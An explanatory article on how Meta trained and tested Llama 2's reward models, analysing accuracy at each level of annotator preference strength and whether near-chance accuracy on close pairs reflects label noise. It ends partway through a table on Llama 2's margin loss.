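# Llama 2 reward model accuracy by strength of human preference

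## How Llama 2's reward models were trained and tested

In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2, a family of large language models with up to 70 billion parameters, along with Llama 2-Chat, a version tuned for conversation. The tuning relied partly on human judgement. Annotators compared pairs of responses, and Meta used their choices to train reward models, which score responses automatically. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the paper that accompanied the release, reports how often these models matched the annotators' choices, grouped by how strong the preference was. When the annotator called the chosen response "significantly better", the reward model built for that kind of data matched the choice 81 to 94% of the time. When the annotator was unsure or saw a negligible difference, it matched about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

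Llama 2 is old, but its paper remains useful because few developers publish how they collected their human preference data. Nathan Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. In *Lecture 8*, his slides for the accompanying course, he writes that "very few" do. The second claim is safer because the same slide gives examples, the HelpSteer datasets behind the chipmaker NVIDIA's open Nemotron models. More broadly, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) scored 13 AI companies and found them less transparent than in 2024.

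When Lambert reviewed the release in *Llama 2*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter, there was no sign that Meta would publish the reward models or the comparisons. Outsiders can therefore read the procedure and results but cannot rerun the test.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on example conversations. Meta collected 27,540 of these from its annotators. The next step is usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the developer trains a reward model on human preferences and then adjusts the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Meta did five rounds of RLHF. The first four used rejection sampling, in which the chat model generated several responses to each prompt, the reward model scored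 them, and Meta fine-tuned the chat model on the best ones. After that, Meta also used proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm in which the model generates one response per prompt and changes a little at every step.

A reward model takes a prompt, any earlier turns of the conversation, and one response, and outputs a single number. Meta built its reward models from chat models, keeping the architecture and replacing only the final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that produces a score. Starting from the chat model gave the reward model the same information. Touvron and colleagues worried that a mismatch could lead the reward model to favour fabricated answers.

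Reward models are trained on comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and writing good answers by hand is slow and hard. Lambert points out that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier for both people and models. Meta's researchers also compared 180 human-written examples with the fine-tuned model's output and found the model's answers were often just as good, which suggested to them that annotators' time was better spent judging answers.

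Annotators could instead rate each response alone, say from 1 to 5. Some projects collect such ratings, but according to Lambert the common practice is to train on relative judgements and keep ratings as extra information. The chosen response in a preference pair is therefore only the better of the two, and both may be wrong.

### How annotators labelled the pairs

Meta screened its annotators with four tests. One had 31 questions, in which candidates graded answers and ranked different answers to the same prompt. To pass, they had to agree with the preferences of Meta's team on more than 26. Because this test selected annotators who judged much as Meta's team did, their labels should be more consistent than those of the general public.

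The annotator began by writing a prompt. Two responses came back, from two different variants of the model and at varying temperatures (temperature is a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is). Meta varied both in order to get responses that differed from each other. The annotator then had to choose one, following written criteria, and finally rated how much better the chosen response was, on four levels:

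- significantly better
- better
- slightly better
- negligibly better / unsure

Annotators had no option to mark a tie, so even if they saw no difference between two responses, they had to pick one. The pair then went into the data with a chosen and a rejected response like any other. The lowest preference level also covers two different cases. An annotator may see a real but tiny advantage, or may have no idea which response is better, perhaps because the subject is beyond them.

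Arena, a public site where users compare models, lets them declare a tie. The AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale in its early work, which has no neutral midpoint, so raters had to favor one response, as they did under Meta's procedure. Lambert lists the number of points and whether ties are allowed among the design choices that change the data.

A typical training pair probably records one person's choice between two responses. Interconnects stated that Meta used "a consensus of 3 votes per pair", but the Llama 2 paper's description of the preference data doesn't mention this. The paper mentions triple review only for a separate set of prompts, on which annotators rated the quality of single answers from 1 to 7 so that Meta could check the reward models' scores against human ratings. Content managers did review annotations before Meta used them, but the listed criteria (consistency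 with the dialogue, following the prompt's instructions, correct language, no prohibited content) suit written answers and do not include a second opinion on which response was better.

Meta collected preferences separately for helpfulness and safety, with different guidelines. Helpfulness meant how well a response met the request. For safety, annotators wrote prompts that they thought would draw out unsafe behaviour, and chose the safest response. They also recorded whether each response was safe. In 18% of the safety pairs only the chosen response was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was. Meta left out every pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed the safer response would also be the one people prefer. This removed one kind of disagreement from the safety data before any reward model was trained or tested on it.

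Meta gathered 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last, as more annotators joined and the existing ones got faster. Anthropic's public helpfulness dataset has 122,387 comparisons. Meta's conversations averaged 3.9 turns. Interconnects estimated that the whole collection cost about $25 million at market rates.

Meta collected comparisons weekly because each improvement in the chat model changed the kind of responses it produced, and a reward model trained only on older responses could quickly become less accurate on the new ones. Meta therefore collected comparisons using the latest chat models before each new round of tuning.

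### From choices to scores

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals can conflict. A detailed answer to a dangerous question may be helpful but unsafe, so a single model would have to learn both when to reward detail and when to penalise it. Meta trained the helpfulness model on all of its helpfulness comparisons and an equal amount of other data, drawn from its safety comparisons and public datasets. It trained the safety model on its safety comparisons and Anthropic's public harmlessness data, with helpfulness comparisons making up about 10% of the training data. Each model went through its data once, because longer training had led to overfitting in earlier experiments.

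Both rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. It assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here r is the score that the reward model gives to a response, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change the probability, so under this model scores are meaningful only relative to each other.

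Training adjusts the reward model so as to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. For a single pair, that amounts to reducing this quantity, the ranking loss:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model scores one response 1.5 and the other 0.5, and the annotator chose the first. The chosen response leads by 1, so the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the annotator had chosen the second response, the lead would be −1, the probability 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down in both cases, but the gradient on the scores is about 2.7 times as large in the second, where the reward model ranked the responses in the wrong order.

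The plain ranking loss uses which response the annotator preferred, but not the four-level rating of how strongly they preferred it. If two pairs have the same scores, they produce the same loss and the same gradient with respect to those scores, even if one is marked "significantly better" and the other "negligibly better / unsure".

If many people judged the same pair, the split in their choices could indicate the strength of preference. If seven out of ten chose the first response, the best-fitting score lead would be ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If all ten chose it, the best-fitting lead would grow without limit. With one choice per pair, the reward model can learn that some differences matter more than others only from patterns across many different pairs.

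Reducing a graded judgement to a binary one was normal practice. Lambert notes that Anthropic did the same with its eight-point scale. Meta modified the plain loss for its final reward models by adding a margin that depended on the rating. The safety model's loss also had a term that trained the model to tell safe responses from unsafe ones.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Reward model accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs (pairs not used in training) in which the model gives the higher score to the response the annotator chose. The model scores each response separately, and the size of the gap between the two scores does not affect accuracy. If the annotator chose the first response, scores of 1.5 and 0.5 count as correct, and so do scores of 0.51 and 0.50. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

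The test judges a reward model's answer only by whether it matches the annotator's choice. If an unsure annotator picked the first response only because they saw no reason to pick the second, a reward model that scores the second one higher has still made an error. Such a pair also counts as much in the average as a pair on which any reader would agree.

Touvron and colleagues regarded reward model accuracy as one of the most important proxies for the final quality of Llama 2-Chat, and expected a better reward model to yield a better chat model, other things being equal. Lambert is warier and calls reward model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because a reward model that learns to classify preferences well does not guarantee the well-behaved chat model the developer wants.

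To test the reward models, Meta held out 1,000 pairs from each batch and pooled them into two sets, Meta Helpfulness and Meta Safety. A thousand pairs would be 18% of the first weekly batch but only 0.4% of the last, so the early weeks, when the chat models were weakest, make up a much larger share of the test sets than of the training data.

Meta ran both of its reward models on both test sets and compared them with three outside systems on the same pairs. Two were public reward models, SteamSHP-XL and one from the Open Assistant project. The third was GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which had an easier task in one respect because it saw both responses together and was asked to choose the better one. All three agreed with Meta's annotators less often than the reward model Meta had trained for the domain being tested. The outside systems had not learned from those annotators' choices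 or from Meta's guidelines, which partly explains the gap.

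## Accuracy at each level of preference strength

Touvron and colleagues sorted the held-out pairs by the annotator's rating and calculated accuracy separately at each level. They ran both reward models on both test sets, with these results in percent:

| Test pairs | Reward model | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
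| Safety | Safety | 94.3 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Safety | Helpfulness | 89.9 | 73.2 | 63.8 | 54.5 | 62.8 |
| Helpfulness | Safety | 64.6 | 57.5 | 53.8 | 52.2 | 56.2 |
| Helpfulness | Helpfulness | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 63.2 |

In every row, accuracy falls at each step down the scale, which Meta's researchers attribute to annotators' subjectivity and the fine details that separate similar responses. The largest drop is between "significantly better" and "better". The Helpfulness model's accuracy on helpfulness pairs falls 13.2 points at that step, then 6.6 and 6.2 points at the next two. The Safety model's accuracy on safety pairs falls 18.0 points at the first step and a little over 10 at each of the others.

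The choice of reward model affects accuracy most when the human preference is strong. On helpfulness pairs, the Safety model is 16.1 percentage points less accurate than the Helpfulness model in the strongest-preference group, but only 2.5 points less accurate in the weakest. On safety pairs, the two models are closer at every level, with a gap of 4.4 points in the strongest group and 0.8 in the weakest. The Helpfulness model probably performs better outside its own domain because its training data were more mixed.

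The paper does not give the number of pairs at each level, but the averages show that both test sets lean towards the weaker ratings. If the four groups were equal in size, the Safety model would average 72.9% on safety pairs instead of the reported 64.5%, and the Helpfulness model would average 66.0% on helpfulness pairs instead of 63.2%. The Safety model's 94.3% accuracy is for "significantly better" pairs, which could make up at most about 24% of the safety test even if every other pair were in the bottom group. The corresponding limit for the helpfulness test is about 33%.

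### Overall scores and the safety breakdown

Meta's two models outscored the outside systems that Meta tested in 2023, although they averaged only 64.5% and 63.2% in their own domains. GPT-4 matched the annotators on 58.6% of helpfulness pairs and 58.1% of safety pairs, the Open Assistant reward model on 53.8% and 53.4%, and SteamSHP-XL on 52.8% and 43.8%. A score below 50% can arise when a model has learned a standard that conflicts with the one being tested, for example by favouring helpful answers to dangerous requests. Meta broke down only its own models' results by rating, so it is unknown whether GPT-4 also did worst on the weakly preferred pairs. A current model might well beat GPT-4's 2023 scores, but outsiders cannot check this without Meta's unreleased comparisons.

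The Helpfulness model did better on other developers' data than on Meta's own. It reached 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, 75.5% on OpenAI's comparisons of summaries and 80.0% on Stanford's data from online forums. Part of the difference may come from which pairs each developer kept. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic left out every comparison with the weakest available rating. Meta kept such pairs, which lower the model's average accuracy on Meta's data.

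Meta also divided the safety pairs by whether each response was safe. The Safety model's accuracy was:

- 94.3% when only the rejected response was unsafe
- 56.9% when both responses were safe
- 59.9% when both were unsafe

Weighting these accuracies by the groups' shares of the safety data (18%, 47% and 35%) gives 64.7%. This is close to the reported average of 64.5%, so the test set probably had a similar mix. The model was therefore right less than 60% of the time on roughly four-fifths of the safety pairs.

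Meta dropped pairs in which annotators preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. This made the remaining pairs with only one safe response easier to judge, because the model only had to recognise which response was unsafe. The Safety model scored 94.3% both on these pairs and on the "significantly better" group. Such pairs may make up much of that group, but Meta did not publish the overlap, and the matching scores could be a coincidence.

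The extra term in the Safety model's loss, which trained the model to tell safe responses from unsafe ones, changed accuracy only slightly. Without the term, the three figures were 93.0%, 56.0% and 59.5%, and the average was 63.7%. The term had a much larger effect on the share of unsafe responses that the model flagged at a fixed cut-off, raising it from 73.0% to 90.4%.

### Whether 55% differs from guessing

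It is tempting to describe the bottom group as pure chance. Whether that is right depends on how many pairs it contains. Suppose there were 1,000. Guessing would give 50% on average, with a standard error (the typical size of the random variation around that average) of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points.

The Helpfulness model's 54.7% accuracy is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. On 1,000 pairs, that 4.7-point gap would be about three standard errors, and guessing would do that well less than once in 500 tries.

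With 250 pairs, the standard error would be 3.2 points, and an accuracy of 54.7% could easily come from guessing. However, Meta held out 1,000 pairs from each of 14 weekly batches, and the averages suggest that weak ratings were common, so the bottom groups probably contain more than 1,000 pairs each. The calculation also treats every pair as independent, but pairs from the same conversation or annotator may be related, which would make the real uncertainty larger.

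The evidence is weaker that the Safety model's 52.2% accuracy on helpfulness pairs is better than chance. On 1,000 pairs, that score would be only 1.4 standard errors above 50%, which guessing could plausibly produce.

### More close pairs in later batches

Touvron and colleagues found that, over successive batches of ratings, the share of "negligibly better / unsure" pairs rose sharply while the share of "significantly better" pairs fell. They attribute this to improvements in the chat model, which meant annotators more often had to choose between two good responses. The prompts also changed, because Meta asked annotators to start with fairly simple ones and move on to more complex ones.

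This shift can lower average accuracy even while the reward model gets better. In an invented example, an early batch is 30% "significantly better", 30% "better", 25% "slightly better" and 15% "negligibly better / unsure", while a late batch is 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. At the Helpfulness model's reported accuracy for each level, it would average 67.9% on the early batch and 61.7% on the late one. A new reward model that was two percentage points better at every level would average 63.7% on the late batch, so it would look worse than the old model did on the early batch.

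Using a fixed set of test pairs or comparing accuracy level by level avoids this problem. Meta's researchers found that larger reward models and more training data generally gave higher accuracy, with no sign of levelling off by the end. The pooled test sets draw more heavily on the early weeks, so they probably contain a larger share of easy pairs than the training data do.

Earlier work at OpenAI offers similar but indirect evidence. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and asked people to compare the summaries. Both summaries in each pair came from the same model at the same temperature. The largest reward model in this comparison, with 6.7 billion parameters, agreed with the labellers on 70.8% of pairs from a small supervised model and 69.7% of pairs from a larger one. On pairs from the larger model after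 reinforcement learning, agreement fell to 62.3%. The labellers' agreement with each other also fell, from 68.6% and 70.8% on the supervised models' pairs to 60.4%, although the last figure has a standard error of 5.9 points.

The same reward model was far more accurate when one summary had an obvious fault. In about 97% of cases, it scored the original summary higher than a version that swapped the participants' roles. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to rate their confidence on a nine-point scale, but these comparisons group the pairs by source, not by that rating.

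Bai and colleagues looked at pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and found that accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They give three reasons: telling good responses apart may take more ability, the training data contain fewer good responses, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. All three would also apply to Meta's later batches.

### A direct repeat in Baichuan 2

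At least one other developer has published accuracy by preference strength. The Chinese company Baichuan described its chat models in *Baichuan 2* (2023), two months after Llama 2 appeared, and reported reward model accuracy at five levels:

| Level | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 81.5% |
| Better | 77.8% |
| Slightly better | 70.2% |
| Negligibly better | 61.1% |
| Unsure | 54.5% |

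The responses came from Baichuan's own models, at different sizes and stages of training. Baichuan used the ranking loss without a margin, so the pattern does not depend on Meta's modified loss. Baichuan's test directly repeats the breakdown with new data and a new reward model, but the published table gives percentages without the number of pairs.

Baichuan separated "unsure" from "negligibly better", which Meta had combined. Accuracy was 54.5% on "unsure" pairs and 6.6 points higher on "negligibly better" pairs. There may be a similar difference within Meta's combined group, but Baichuan's figures cannot be applied directly to Meta's data, because Meta's accuracy on the combined group was about the same as Baichuan's on "unsure" pairs alone.

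Baichuan's model was about as accurate as Meta's Helpfulness model on the strongest and weakest preferences, but it scored 10.3 points higher on "better" pairs and 9.3 points higher on "slightly better" ones. It may have been a better model, or the annotators may have understood the labels differently.

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for the second explanation. The researchers collected 40,476 comparisons through two annotation companies, using a scale from "slightly better" to "much better" in each direction. The combined ratings clustered around "better" on either side in the data from Scale AI, but around no preference in the multilingual data from Translated. The researchers suspect that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, leaving smaller differences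 between responses. Either way, "slightly better" need not mean the same thing in different datasets.

Wang and colleagues tested their reward models on outside benchmarks and did not break accuracy down by preference strength. One benchmark, RM-Bench, sorts its pairs by difficulty. A pair is easy if the correct response is longer or more heavily formatted, and hard if the incorrect one is. Their English reward model scored 92.1% on easy pairs, 85.7% on normal ones and 71.1% on hard ones. People had checked which responses were correct, so RM-Bench tests whether style misleads the model, and its results are only loosely comparable with Meta's table.

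### Breakdowns by the model's own confidence

Several other studies sort pairs by the model's confidence rather than the strength of the human preference. Bai and colleagues compared accuracy at each score gap with the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. Accuracy closely matched the predictions for a model trained only on helpfulness data. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident, meaning it was right somewhat more often than its scores implied.

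*CAMEL* (2026) applies the same idea to a language model that answers "A" or "B". Its confidence score is the absolute value of log(P(A)/P(B)), which is zero when the two answers are equally likely. Accuracy rose sharply with confidence, and errors were concentrated among low-confidence decisions. But the analysis used training examples, so it is weaker evidence about new pairs than Meta's held-out test.

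*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports a similar pattern using ten reward models. It measures preference strength as the average amount by which the models scored the chosen response above the rejected one, which is negative when they scored the rejected one higher. The larger this average was, the more often the original label agreed with GPT-4's. Because both the strength measure and the labels used for comparison came from models, the result may partly reflect biases that the models share.

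These studies support the idea that accuracy varies from pair to pair, but they do not repeat Meta's test. A well-calibrated model is, by definition, right more often when it is more confident, but its confidence can differ considerably from the strength of people's preferences.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model with a margin loss like Meta's, then fitted cut-offs to convert its score differences into seven preference levels. These differences predicted human ratings poorly. On 448 test pairs from NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, the model matched the annotators' level exactly 16.1% of the time, barely above the 14.3% expected by chance, and came within one level 48.7% of the time. A model that learned the cut-offs during training was exactly right 29.7% of the time and within one level 72.5% of the time. The paper also reports about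 55% and 85% for that method on validation data, so the result depends heavily on the choice of pairs.

### Breakdowns by human consistency

One annotator's rating of "significantly better" does not guarantee that other people would agree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that in 11% of examples in the MultiPref dataset and 15% in HelpSteer2, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. The paper also sorts pairs by whether several annotators agreed and compares how decisively reward models favour one response, which is a different measure from accuracy.

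A small experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, is closer to Meta's breakdown. Ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, but in only 17 (58.6%) of the 29 they had first rated "slightly better". With so few pairs, the lower figure is within one standard error of 50%. The experiment involved no reward model, but it shows a similar weakness in the labels for close pairs.

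The researchers responded by testing their models only on "much better" pairs. Other projects also remove weak preferences. Anthropic dropped its weakest ratings from the dataset, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) excludes from training the 22% of samples whose overall preference came to zero. When the test data has no weak pairs, it is impossible to calculate a figure comparable to Meta's 55%.

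## What near-chance accuracy shows about label noise

The 55% accuracy on the weakest pairs has several possible explanations. The most obvious is that the labels are close to random because the annotators were unsure or saw almost no difference between the responses. Another is that the labels are sound but the reward model predicts them poorly.

### Four explanations

A reward model could score close to 50% on a set of pairs like any of these invented examples:

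- The responses are equally good. Asked for the capital of Peru, one response reads "The capital of Peru is Lima" and the other "Lima is the capital of Peru". The annotator has to pick one, and no model could predict which.
- One annotator's choice is inconsistent. Two packing lists for a week's hike are identical except that one leaves out a water filter. An annotator who notices picks the complete list, but at the end of a long shift the same person misses the gap and picks either.
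- Annotators hold stable but different preferences. Asked how to get red wine out of a shirt, one response gives two sentences and the other ten numbered steps. Half the annotators would pick the short one every time, and half the long one.
- The reward model misses a real difference. Two haiku about rain differ only in that one has an extra syllable in its last line. Annotators count the syllables and all pick the correct poem, though they call the difference negligible. The reward model cannot count syllables and scores the two alike.

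Meta's bottom group probably contains some of each. Only the packing list involves an annotator mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, distinguishes label noise, in which annotators make mistakes or disagree, from preference ambiguity, in which several answers are valid because users want different things. The wine-stain pair is ambiguous, but with only one label per pair, it looks the same as noise.

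### The argument from accuracy to noise

The case for blaming the labels has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The reward model's accuracy on the weakest pairs is close to 50%.
2. The reward model is competent, because it matches annotators on 81 to 94% of the strongest pairs.
3. Therefore the labels on the weakest pairs are mostly noise.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* describes ten reward models trained on the same pairs in different orders. The average score difference was near zero for many pairs and negative for others. The researchers treat a negative average as a sign that the label may be wrong. In one case the average was −5.86 with a standard deviation of 0.75, so the models were nearly unanimous against the label. But models trained on the same data can make the same mistakes, and their agreement is then weak evidence of a bad label.

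The first premise is sound. The second is true of the strongest pairs, but a model that judges those well may still judge close ones badly. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tested public reward models on RewardBench, a set of pairs in which people had verified which response was better. One 7-billion-parameter model scored 97.8% on ordinary chat pairs and 50.7% on a harder set built from trick questions and subtly different responses. The labels had been checked, so the near-chance score came from the model's errors. Some of the hard pairs were designed to fool automatic judges, so they are not typical of Meta's close pairs, but they show that the conclusion does not follow from the premises.

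Meta's results also suggest that the model's ability affects accuracy. On the weakest helpfulness pairs, the Helpfulness model scored 2.5 points higher than the Safety model against the same labels. Average accuracy was still rising with model size and training data, which would be surprising if label noise alone were limiting it.

Some algebra shows why accuracy cannot settle the matter. Let a be the measured accuracy, p the probability that the reward model picks the response most annotators would choose, and q the probability that a single label does. If the errors of the model and the label are independent, the two match when both side with the majority or both go against it:

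a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

This rearranges to

2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Each bracket is 0 for random guessing and 1 for always matching the majority. The Helpfulness model's accuracy on the weakest pairs was 0.547, so the product is 0.094. That product could come from perfect labels and a model with p = 0.547, a perfect model and labels with q = 0.547, or a model and labels that each match the majority 65.3% of the time.

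The independence assumption is also doubtful. Suppose the model and the label always match the majority on half the pairs in a group, which are easy, and are independent coin tosses on the other half. Each matches the majority on 75% of pairs overall. The formula predicts an accuracy of 62.5%, but the actual accuracy is 75%, because the model and the label make all their errors in the same half. If difficulty varies this way within Meta's bottom group, the model, the labels or both could be worse than the formula implies.

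### What repeated labels would reveal

Meta could narrow the possibilities by having a second annotator judge the same pairs. If two annotators choose independently and each sides with the majority with probability q, the probability A that they agree satisfies

2A − 1 = (2q − 1)²

Suppose annotators agreed on 60% of the weakest pairs. Then 2q − 1 would be 0.447 and q about 72%. A model that always sided with the majority would match a single label 72% of the time, which is the highest accuracy possible. Since the product is 0.094, p would be about 60%. The labels would be noisy, but the model would also score well below that maximum.

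By the same formula, annotators would agree on only 50.4% of these pairs if the model were perfect. Meta did not publish an agreement rate for any level of preference strength. Touvron and colleagues say only that annotators agreed more often on distinct responses than on similar ones.

The formula assumes that all pairs are equally hard, which gives a ceiling of 72% when two annotators agree 60% of the time. At the other extreme, if a fifth of the pairs were unanimous and the rest were coin tosses, the annotators would still agree 60% of the time, but the ceiling would be only 60%. An agreement rate of 60% is therefore compatible with any ceiling from 60% to 72%. The ceiling is never lower than the agreement rate, so if two annotators agreed on clearly more than 54.7% of Meta's weakest helpfulness pairs, label noise alone could not explain the model's 54.7% accuracy on them.

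The test could use just 500 of the more than 1.4 million comparisons Meta collected. With 500 pairs, the standard error on an agreement rate near 50% is about 2.2 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 60% from chance.

The formulas can be applied to OpenAI's 2020 summarisation study. For summaries written by models trained with reinforcement learning, labellers agreed with each other 60.4% of the time, and the reward model agreed with them 62.3% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, a single label would have matched the majority about 73% of the time and the reward model about 77%. The labellers' agreement rate is so uncertain that the reward model's figure could easily be anywhere from 72 to 91%. Still, a reward model with 62% accuracy may match the majority on roughly three pairs in four.

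A second annotator cannot separate all four explanations. That also takes repeat judgements by the same person and, for some pairs, a larger panel:

| Explanation | Same annotator, asked again | Second annotator | Large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good responses | Repeats the choice about half the time | Agrees about half the time | Splits evenly |
| Inconsistent choice | Repeats it more often than not | Agrees more often than not | Leans towards one response |
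| Stable but different preferences | Nearly always repeats it | Agrees if they share the preference | Splits, but each person is consistent |
| Difference missed by the model | Nearly always repeats it | Nearly always agrees | Nearly unanimous |

The researchers would need to wait between judgements and swap the order of the responses. Otherwise, an annotator could look consistent by remembering the first choice or always picking the response on the left. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports frequent reversals of slight preferences, which fit equally good responses or inconsistent choices better than stable taste, but the sample is tiny.

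### What an ideal model would score

The Bradley-Terry model gives another reason to expect low accuracy on close pairs. It treats each choice as probabilistic, so even a perfect ranker will miss some labels, though it always gives the higher score to the response people are more likely to choose. If every pair in a group has the same true score gap, the ranker's expected accuracy is σ(gap), where σ is the logistic function, and this approaches 50% as the gap shrinks to zero.

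Gaps of 0.19, 0.44, 0.73 and 1.43 give accuracies of 54.7%, 60.9%, 67.5% and 80.7%, which are the Helpfulness model's figures in Meta's table. A perfect ranker could have produced the whole row, with only the gap between responses changing from group to group. Low accuracy on close pairs is therefore no sign of a defective model or careless annotators, though the calculation assumes a perfect ranker and so cannot show that Meta's model was one.

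The Bradley-Terry model also doesn't specify where the randomness comes from. Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, describes observed preferences as a noisy reflection of each item's underlying strength. A probability of 0.55 could mean that each annotator would choose the same response 55% of the time, or that 55% of annotators firmly prefer one response and 45% the other. These two cases can't be distinguished when each pair gets only one label.

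An ideal model would also give the two responses in a close pair similar scores, but real reward models often do not. In *Diverging Preferences*, a public model called Skywork gave one response an average win probability of 0.84 on pairs where no annotator opposed the majority's choice, and 0.76 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. A Bradley-Terry model that the researchers trained on majority labels was less extreme, at 0.79 and 0.66.

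### How often annotators agree

Meta attributes the fall in accuracy to subjectivity and fine details, which cover more than one of the four possible causes. Subjectivity suggests stable differences between people, while fine details could mislead the annotator, the reward model or both. The paper includes no test that would separate these causes.

Meta's published agreement statistics come from a different exercise, in which people compared Llama 2-Chat with other companies' chat models. Three annotators independently judged each pair of responses on a seven-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Meta measured their agreement with Gwet's AC2, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and gives partial credit for near misses. It ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 depending on the models compared. Agreement was lower when the two models won about equally often, as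 with Llama 2-Chat 70B and ChatGPT, and higher when one was clearly better.

This supports the idea that people disagree more on close comparisons, but AC2 on a seven-point scale cannot replace A in the formula above. The responses also came from different companies' models, so they probably differed more than two responses from Meta's own models would. Agreement on safety was much higher, at 0.70 to 0.95, but annotators were judging whether a single response broke the safety rules. That question is more clear-cut than which of two safe answers is better.

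The use of three raters here may explain why Lambert claimed in a 2023 post that Meta took three votes per preference pair. The paper does not confirm this claim. If a single label sides with the majority 72% of the time, a majority vote of three does so about 81% of the time, so three votes would make the accuracy ceiling considerably higher. Lambert also described the "significantly better" pairs as ones with a strong consensus among labellers, but if one person labelled each pair, the rating records only how strongly that person felt.

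Meta compared its reward models' scores with the triple-reviewed ratings of single answers, and average scores rose with the ratings for both helpfulness and safety. Touvron and colleagues concluded that the models were well calibrated, and Lambert noted that the trend was a straight line but the error bars were substantial. The result is good evidence that the models could distinguish poor answers from excellent ones. It is little evidence about close pairs, because average scores can rise steadily while individual scores vary too much to separate two answers of similar quality.

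Lambert and colleagues write that accuracy on test sets from Anthropic and OpenAI has a ceiling of 60 to 70% because annotators disagree. They take this range from earlier work, and it does not cover Meta's data. It also seems to conflict with Meta's results, since the Helpfulness model scored above 70% on comparisons from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The 60 to 70% range may be closer to the rate at which two annotators agree. If all pairs were equally hard, that much agreement would put the accuracy ceiling at 72 to 82%, which would be consistent with Meta's scores.

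### Whether disagreement is error

Lambert lists "Is disagreement noise or signal?" as an open question in the 2026 lecture, and his own account has elements of both. To illustrate how noisy preference data can be, he shows two ChatGPT responses with very similar content. He also argues that preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on how the choice is framed, and have many dimensions that a reward model reduces to one number. The RLHF Book adds that low accuracy across respondents may mask differences in context between users. A reward model can average over those differences without resolving them.

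The most direct evidence comes from *Diverging Preferences*, which uses the datasets MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs, with four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, with three to five each). Annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories, allowing more than one cause per pair. The most common cause was how much detail people wanted, which contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Vague prompts contributed to 20% and 22%. Factual and other errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, appeared in 14% and 24%.

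The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotator error. That conclusion is less certain for Meta's weakest pairs, because the study left out the disagreements most like them, those in which every annotator had only a slight preference or saw a tie. The researchers also inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the responses. The case for stable taste would be stronger if the same annotators had judged the pairs again and made the same choices.

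*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions whether there is always a preference to measure. It places labels on a spectrum from stable preferences that the task captures well, through weak ones that depend on context or form during the task, to choices with no preference behind them. It argues that the field has no tools yet for telling where a given label falls. An annotator who had no view but had to choose has not made an error, and collecting more votes on that pair would not reveal a preference that the first label missed.

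## How training can use or discard weak preferences

For Llama 2, Meta kept every preference pair and trained the reward model to score the preferred response higher by a wider margin when the annotator's preference was stronger. For Llama 3, it discarded pairs with weak preferences.

### Llama 2's margin loss

Meta modified the ranking loss by subtracting a margin, m, from the score difference:

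loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

The margin depends on the annotator's rating, and Meta tried a small and a large set of values. The gradient on the two scores now has size σ(m − lead), where the lead is r_chosen − r_rejected. The table gives this weight for a pair in which the chosen response already leads by 1:

| Rating | Small margin | Weight | Large margin | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
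| Significantly better | 1 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.88 |
| Better | 2/3 | 0.42 | 2 | 0.73 |
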